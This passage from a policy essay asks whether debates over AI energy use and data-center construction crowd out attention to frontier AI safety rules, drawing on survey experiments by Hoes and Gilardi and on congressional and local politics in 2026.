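Wiener, Newsom, Hochul, Cox and Heinrich are prominent because they have been active on several of these subjects, so their individual records can show that supporting both the buildout and safety rules is possible, but not how common it is. A better test would take everyone who voted on BAAJA and see who signs on to the AI bills in the next Congress, comparing members within each party because party explains so much of the vote. Even then, roll calls could not show whether a member who supports both would have done more for safety if AI had needed no new power plants.

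### What experiments show about attention

The best experimental evidence on whether one worry about AI displaces another tests whether talk about human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, not the reverse. Critics of such talk have long argued that it does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

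Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results. They showed some participants news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic risk, and showed others headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. They then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

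The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large drop in concern about immediate harms would have been hard to miss.

The result weakens the idea that each person has a fixed amount of concern about AI, so that any new worry must push out an old one. It therefore gives some reason to doubt that news about electricity makes people forget frontier risk. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about the weaker worry reduced the stronger one. With energy, a familiar concern about bills would displace a weaker concern about catastrophe, which might be easier to displace.

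The headlines also don't closely match how abundance advocates present AI. Stories about catastrophe and bias both describe AI as dangerous, but a story about power plants may present it as an ordinary industry that needs supplies. The headlines about benefits come closer, though promising medical discoveries is still different from arguing over a substation. Survey respondents can also rate two risks as equally worrying without having to choose which one to call a senator about.

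The experiments show even less about institutions. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey participant can add a worry without dropping another, but a Senate committee that schedules a hearing on electrical transformers has to hold its hearing on model testing on another day. The experiments therefore bear mainly on voters' attention, not on industry money, the dislike of veto points or legislative time.

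No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether presenting AI as a matter of energy or growth reduces concern about frontier risk. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read an article on data centers and power bills, faster growth, or a topic unrelated to AI, then ask about their support for specific safety rules. They should also make participants divide a fixed budget or rank several bills, since people who can support everything don't have to prioritize one concern over another. Testing legislative staff would be more useful, but recruiting enough of them would be much harder.

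Until someone does this, analysis of a similar claim offers some help. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The claim that energy crowds out safety can fail at any of the same steps. For example, the Trump administration did remove Biden's safety terms, which passes the first step, but hostility to Biden's AI rules explains the removal equally well, so the claim may well fail the second.

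### Whether fights over data centers displace the debate about AI

Opponents of the buildout may also draw attention away from frontier AI risk. Vox argued in 2026 that fights over local data centers displace the debate about AI itself. If that is right, the abundance movement and its critics are making the same mistake by focusing on data centers.

The local measures of 2026 and the debate over BAAJA fit this argument, since neither had much to do with AI models. House Democrats also split over construction. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a freeze on data-center construction in June, while Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, wanted to "keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead." A party divided over whether to build may find it harder to agree on what to do about the models, especially when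 the same committee handles both energy and AI.

The argument is much weaker for local governments. A county board can refuse a building permit, but it can't inspect a company's models or require tests before release. Its hearing on noise doesn't displace a debate about loss of control, because the board couldn't have settled that debate anyway. Any displacement has to happen among people who can choose which subject to take up, such as members of Congress, journalists and national advocacy groups.

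Opposition to nearby data centers rose sharply in the same year that Congress produced its most demanding AI proposals, so it is hard to argue that the local fights did much harm to the push for federal safety rules. They may even have helped, since they showed politicians that voters cared about AI companies and gave supporters of testing a threat to use in negotiations. But the year's AI incidents probably did more than the local fights to produce the new bills, so the timing can't show that the fights did no harm.

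The danger Vox describes is more likely to appear when a fight ends. A company can pay for its grid upgrades, install quieter equipment and give the town money for its schools. That would meet most of the neighbors' demands, and many neighbors would reasonably stop objecting. If national politicians had treated the neighbors' anger as their main reason to regulate AI, they would lose that reason without having required anyone to test a model.
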